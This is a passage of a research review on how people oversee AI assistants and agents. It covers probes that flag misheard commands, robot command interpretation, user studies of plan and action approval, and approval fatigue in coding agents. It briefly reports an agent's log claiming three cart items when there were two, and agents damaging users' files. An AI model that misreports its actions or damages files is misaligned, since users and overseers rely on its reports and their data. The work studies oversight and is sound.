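Unnecessary questions should be rare. The predictor correctly passed 98.6% to 99.5% of the recordings that the models could transcribe perfectly, so 1,000 such recordings would lead to 5 to 14 unnecessary questions. Most of its mistakes were between neighbouring classes, especially minor and moderate, and confusing those two wouldn't matter if both led to a question.

Letting minor errors through can be risky. One wrong word in a ten-word command counts as minor, but that word could be "John" instead of "Joan". For minor errors like this, the assistant could read back the name instead of asking the user to repeat the whole command.

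Javadi and colleagues propose the clarifying question but didn't try it with users. Their test was also somewhat easier than real use, because they left out sentences that the model got wrong without noise and recordings close to the boundaries between classes. The predictor was trained on recordings with noise and echo, so it might well fail to flag "white lice" in a quiet room. Glazer and colleagues trained a similar probe on the states of Whisper's decoder, and it separated perfect transcripts from the worst ones with up to 93.4% accuracy. That probe can only be used once the transcript has been produced, and transcripts between perfect and worst would be harder to classify.

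### From a concept to what the user wants

These studies compared their readings with the words in a recording, the answer to a quiz question or the tone an actor used. None tested whether a model's internal state contains the intent behind a command. The table shows what evidence each study adds on the other two claims and what someone without specialist training could do with the output.

| Study | Present? | Used? | For an untrained overseer |
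|---|---|---|---|
| Sternberg and colleagues | Spoken words | Not tested by patching | Too many candidate words |
| Billa | Fragments of a transcript | Yes, since deleting text information ruined the answers | A rough idea of the topic |
| Glazer and colleagues | Sound, meaning and signs of a bad transcript | Yes, for some errors | A warning, if software displays it |
| Fan and colleagues | Concepts linked to a clip | The sound is; the readable words are less certain | Easy to misread without help |
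| Peng and Nuchged | Tone of voice | Often only in part | Could suggest more understanding than there was |
| Javadi and colleagues | Signs of a misheard recording | Not tested | Yes, as a question from the assistant |

The most usable outputs don't show the activations at all. A user who hears "Could you say that again?" can supply the missing information without knowing anything about layers. To read a list of top-ranked tokens, someone has to choose the layer and position, ignore incidental associations, and avoid picking only the words they expected. No study in the table counted how many mistakes overseers found using its output.

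Testing whether a probe can identify the cup a person meant would require a separate experiment. Researchers could ask people to choose a cup privately, then point and speak, and train the probe to predict their choices. They would test it on new people and patch the activations it reads to see whether the arm switches cups. If the probe was right 90% of the time, the robot could ask "the blue one?" whenever the probe and the arm's target disagreed. It would still miss errors when both picked the same wrong cup.

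All of this requires access to the model's internal activations. Billa could examine two open models this way but not Gemini, which is available only as an online service. Users of a commercial assistant and outside auditors would depend on the developer to run the probe and report the results.

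## Do people catch more mistakes when they can see the interpretation?

An assistant can show its interpretation as an outline on a camera image, a transcript or a written plan, but this prevents a wrong action only if the user notices the mistake. Several experiments have measured how often people do. The one closest to the cup command is in *Situated Language Understanding with Human-like and Visualization-Based Transparency* (Perlmutter, Kernfeld and Cakmak, 2016), which presented LUCIT, a system that lets a household robot follow speech and pointing. The experiment tested whether people gave commands more successfully when they could see what the robot had seen, heard and inferred.

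### How LUCIT interprets a command

One depth camera faces the room and another faces the user. LUCIT already knows which objects are in the room. The robot can pick up an object, place what it is holding on a surface, or clean a surface. To interpret a command, LUCIT looks for the action and target that give the highest value of:

*P(action | context)* × *P(target | action, scene)* × *P(gesture | target, scene)* × *P(words | action, target, scene)*

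This formula follows from Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence given a command into the probability of the command given the evidence. The four factors are:

- *P(action | context)* is the probability of the action in the current situation. If the robot's hand is empty, it can only pick something up, so that action gets 1.
- *P(target | action, scene)* is the probability of the target, given the action and what is in the room. Every target of the right type is equally likely, so two cups get 0.5 each.
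- *P(gesture | target, scene)* measures how well the pointing direction, a line from the user's head through her hand, fits the target.
- *P(words | action, target, scene)* measures how well the words fit. LUCIT replaces this probability with a simple count of the words that match the action, the target or things near the target.

Suppose the robot's hand is empty and it sees only two cups. The user says "pick up the blue cup", but the camera misjudges her arm, so the line runs closer to the white cup. With invented values for the pointing, and without the words for nearby things, the calculation is:

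| Target | Action | Target type | Pointing | Matching words | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cup | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 (pick up, blue, cup) | 0.6 |
| White cup | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 (pick up, cup) | 0.5 |

LUCIT chooses the blue cup, so the words correct the pointing error. But the count gives "blue" so little weight that LUCIT would choose the white cup if the pointing fitted it more than one and a half times as well as the blue one.

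### When pointing helped and when it hurt

Perlmutter and colleagues first tested LUCIT with five people. Each person gave 15 commands in each of four sessions, for a total of 300 trials. Many trials took more than one attempt, and the table shows the share of attempts in which LUCIT identified the right target.

| Instructions to participants | From speech | From pointing | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
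| Name the target, don't point | 90.1% | – | 88.9% |
| Describe it indirectly, don't point | 52.1% | – | 52.1% |
| Name the target and point | 78.7% | 7.4% | 64.8% |
| Describe it indirectly and point | 23.2% | 14.8% | 56.5% |

Pointing alone almost never identified the target, often because the camera lost track of the person or misjudged the direction. Pointing also led some people to give vaguer commands, such as "pick that up", which left LUCIT dependent on its weakest source of evidence.

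Even so, pointing more than doubled accuracy in the last session. A gesture too imprecise to pick out one object in a room can still settle a choice between two. When someone said "Pick up the cup" and pointed roughly towards the red one, LUCIT could rule out the green one. In the third session, the words were usually enough, and the bad pointing data lowered accuracy overall.

### Adding a screen or a headset

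Twenty other people then used LUCIT in three sessions of 15 commands. In the first session, the robot confirmed each command much as a person might, by looking and pointing at the target and asking, for example, "You would like me to pick up the red cup, is that correct?"

In the other two sessions, participants also had a display, on a screen in one session and in a virtual-reality headset in the other. It showed the camera's view with the detected objects coloured and numbered, a cursor where the participant was pointing, the last words the robot had recognised and the command it had inferred. With the headset, participants pointed by moving their heads instead of their arms. The display was removed for the last five of the fifteen commands.

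With the screen, participants' confirmed commands were correct significantly more often, and each attempt took significantly less time. Perlmutter and colleagues show the size of these gains only in a graph. The headset produced no significant gain on either measure.

The displays also changed how people gave commands. Pointing helped identify the target in about 10% of commands in the first session, 30% with the screen and 50% with the headset. More than half the participants used the robot's object labels at least once, as in "Pick up object 72". One participant discovered that the robot had transcribed "dust" as "does" and so had missed the verb.

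The gains did not last once the display was gone. The displays also did not change how well participants thought they understood the robot, since they already rated their understanding very highly in the first session. Eleven participants liked the screen best, eight preferred the robot's speech and gestures with no display, and one preferred the headset. Opinion was sharply divided on the version with no display, which ten people ranked last.

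### Practice, and knowing the right answer

Everyone used the robot without a display first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Perlmutter and colleagues chose this order to look for lasting effects of the display, which would have contaminated a later session without one. They corrected for practice by assuming that people improve by the same percentage from the first session to the second as from the second to the third.

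But people often learn fastest at the start. Suppose practice alone cuts the time per command by 20% after the first session and by 5% after the second. Correcting the first improvement for only a 5% practice effect would leave a reduction of about 16% (1 − 0.80/0.95) attributed to the display, even if the display had no effect.

Two results suggest that practice doesn't fully explain the gains. The gains disappeared in the last five commands of each session, where practice should still have helped. People using the headset also gained less than people using the screen, though practice should have helped both groups equally. Neither result is conclusive, because five commands give a less precise measurement than ten and the headset may have caused difficulties of its own.

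Participants also knew exactly what the right answer was, because pictures showed them the room before and after each command, with the target highlighted. They could compare the display with a definite goal, whereas a user at home may have only a rough idea of where she wants the cup.

Participants who confirmed a wrong command had accepted a mistake, and they did this less often with the screen. But that may be because they gave clearer commands and the robot made fewer mistakes to begin with. To find out whether a display helps people catch mistakes, researchers have to control how many mistakes the robot makes.

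### Repairing database queries

In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024) gave people only wrong interpretations to repair. The commands were typed questions about a database, so the experiment wasn't multimodal. Models had translated the questions into SQL, a database query language, and each translation contained at least one error. The 26 participants, who ranged from beginners to experienced SQL users, repaired as many translations as they could in 45 minutes.

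For each query, participants had either no help or one of three aids. The first explained the query step by step and let them use a drop-down menu to change what a word referred to. The second drew a diagram of the query, and the third was a chatbot that asked questions about it.

| Help | Repaired correctly | Average time for correct repairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Explanation and menus | 56% | 111 seconds |
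| Diagram | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Chatbot | 53% | 129 seconds |

These differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.82). Yet half the participants ranked the explanation as the most useful option, so people's preferences are weak evidence of whether an aid helps them.

Ning and colleagues may have missed a benefit because they counted attempts in which participants ignored the aid as attempts without help. Experts ignored the explanation for about half the queries that came with it, and beginners for only 14%. This put more work by experts in the group without help, which would raise that group's score. The experiment also included no correct queries, so it can't show whether the aids would have led people to change queries that were already correct.

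### Hidden code in plain words

Most users can't read code, so another approach is to translate it back into ordinary language. In *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023), another text-only experiment, spreadsheet users typed a request, a model wrote hidden code to carry it out, and a second program turned the code into steps the user could edit.

In one example from the paper, a journalist has a table of astronauts and types "calculate average mission length". Paraphrased, the restatement reads:

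```
1. add a new column called "Mission Length"
2. divide the hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears under "Missions"
```

The model has assumed that every mission name contains "STS", as space shuttle mission names do. Astronauts who never flew on the shuttle get an empty cell, which makes the journalist suspicious. She then finds the cause in the steps and changes the second one so that it counts the missions properly.

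Other errors in the same column are harder to notice. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on one shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission, so his average is 1,653.5 hours. The faulty code counts only one mission and gives 3,307. His cell is filled and looks plausible, so a user who checked only the results could easily miss the error. She could find it by reading step 2 if she knew that not every mission name contains "STS".

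The experiment compared 12 people who saw such steps with 12 who got only general advice on writing requests. Everyone completed all three tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the steps prevent mistakes. The group with the steps averaged 33 minutes and the other group 28, a difference that could be due to chance.

The steps describe the code accurately if the translation program works, but they don't fully determine it. When the model wrote new code from unchanged steps, that code produced the same output about 85% of the time. A user who corrects one step might therefore accidentally change something else, and would have to read the new steps to find out.

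### Plans that people trusted

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can find mistakes in a plan before an assistant carries it out. In a simulation, 248 participants worked with a text-based agent built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The six tasks included setting an alarm, exchanging money and planning a trip. The agent's plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

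Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. For the three flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of these answers were right, depending on the task and the group. Averaged over the tasks, people who could neither edit nor intervene trusted the flawed plans almost as often as the correct ones (86% versus 87% of the time).

These figures somewhat understate how well people did. The researchers counted trusting the credit card plan as a mistake because experts had found faults in it, but the agent still got the right result from that plan 78% of the time without help.

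The currency plan is a clearer case. The user wanted to buy euros and also sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions in one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one transaction and never succeeded unless someone split the step. The instructions had explained this rule, but 80% to 89% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it. Participants had to understand how the system worked as well as what the user wanted to find this mistake.

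Editing helped a little with the currency plan, raising success from zero to between 10% and 13%. It did harm elsewhere, because people introduced errors into correct plans. With automatic execution, the alarm task succeeded 95% of the time when people couldn't edit the plan and 75% when they could.

Approving each action worked better in one case, the trip task, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% to 23% when people could step in, but most participants still let the wrong trip through. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

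### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, on improving what users see when an agent browses the web for them. The user types a request, and the agent displays its plan, every action and a series of screenshots. In the first study, participants found this record long and repetitive and missed small errors that mattered. One participant believed a log entry in which the agent reported putting three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

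The researchers then tried shorter displays. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably, so a tidy account of the process can distract people from the result.

The final design listed the requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The researchers measured its effect with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

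- Participants found errors faster (*g* = −0.65).
- Their accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18).
- When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85).

The experiment had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is still a concern, because a user who feels sure sees no reason to check again and may not realise that she has stopped checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) interviewed 12 people about their everyday use of AI and found that they could describe such lapses afterwards but might not recognise one as it happened.

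### What a high approval rate shows

The largest body of data on how people respond to requests for approval comes from coding agents, which typically ask before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

People could approve 97% of requests and still be paying attention, since most of the requests are probably harmless. If 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.0%. A reviewer who catches only one or two of the dangerous ones, and approves everything else, would approve about 99.9%. The rates are nearly identical even though one reviewer is far better. The figure for plans has a similar weakness, since a developer may reject a plan because she changed her mind rather than because she found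 a mistake.

Attention has to be measured with planted mistakes. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These testers were working in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automatic check would replace most requests for approval. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the drop over a session suggests that people get used to approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval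 may come from habit, fatigue and the need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust.

People who are generally careful still seem to approve some actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't. These answers are self-reported and may well understate the habit.

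Some approval requests don't give even an attentive user enough information to check them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request did not reveal what would happen. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` names a script but doesn't show what the script will delete. A household robot that asked "Take cup_2?" would have the same problem.

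### Confirming, choosing and undoing

A robot can let the user catch a misreading by asking for confirmation before it acts, offering several interpretations to choose from, or acting at once and letting the user undo the result.

| Method | A mistake gets through if | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | The user says yes without noticing | A question for every command |
| Choose | The right interpretation isn't listed, or the user picks another | Time to produce and read the list |
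| Undo | The user doesn't notice, or nobody can reverse the action | The wrong action and its reversal |

None of the experiments above compared all three, but a rough calculation shows what the choice between confirming and undoing depends on. Suppose a user gives 100 commands and the assistant misreads 10. Each confirmation takes 3 seconds and catches 7 of the 10 mistakes, and each wrong action costs *w* seconds to notice and reverse:

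*time lost with confirmation* = 100 × 3 + 3*w*

*time lost with undo* = 10*w*

Undo and confirmation waste the same amount of time when *w* is about 43 seconds. If a virtual panel in the wrong place wastes 10 seconds, undo wastes 100 seconds in total and confirmation wastes 330. If a robot's trip to the wrong room wastes two minutes, undo wastes 1,200 seconds and confirmation wastes 660. When nobody can reverse the action, as with a message sent to the wrong person, this comparison doesn't apply and the assistant should ask before acting.

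If people catch fewer mistakes after dozens of requests, a robot that confirms every harmless command also leaves the user with less attention for a dangerous one. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests show whether an action is reversible, which would help people decide where to look closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of the developers said they would give agents more autonomy if the agents' actions were limited, easy to observe or reversible.

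Choosing has an advantage when two interpretations are close. A robot that asks "the blue cup or the white cup?" draws attention to the one detail in doubt, whereas "Shall I put the cup on the table?" leaves it out. There is little evidence for this advantage. The drop-down menus in the database experiment didn't improve repairs, but they came with an explanation, so their separate effect is unknown. A long list can also be slow to produce, as IntenBot's was. Two or three candidates would probably be enough for the cups, though, and a system like LUCIT already has a score for each.

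Undo works best when the result is easy to see. A user can see a cup on the wrong table, but she may not notice that an item is missing from a shopping cart. To find such mistakes, people currently have to rely on the agent's own report, which may be inaccurate, or read through the record of its actions, according to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026). Undo may also not suit people who are still deciding what they want. ConverseMR's users, for example, often revised their panels but rarely asked to restore an earlier arrangement.

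### What a third party is missing

A third party can't use any of these methods the way the user can. An auditor who reads "Take the white cup?" doesn't know the answer, can't choose the right cup from a list and wouldn't know which action to undo.

The auditor may at least see that the user said yes, but this is weak evidence that the interpretation was right if people approve most things. Suppose a robot's interpretations are right 80% of the time and users accept all of the right ones. If users reject half of the wrong ones, a yes in the log raises the probability that the interpretation was right from 80% to 89% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1)). If they catch only 13.6% of the wrong ones, as the testers did with dangerous commands, the probability rises only to 82%. The log would be more useful if it also stored what the user saw when she agreed, because the auditor could then tell whether she had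 any chance of noticing the mistake.

Many participants in these experiments missed mistakes even though pictures or written instructions told them what the right result was. Real auditors don't have such a record of what the user intended. Users' intentions also change. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people change their idea of a correct result while the agent was working, and one participant noticed an error and decided it was acceptable. An auditor who compared the result with the original request would count that error as a failure.

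An auditor or an automatic check can catch some mistakes without knowing what the user wanted. It can flag a command to delete a company's database, because almost nobody wants to do that, but it wouldn't flag taking the white cup when the user meant another one.
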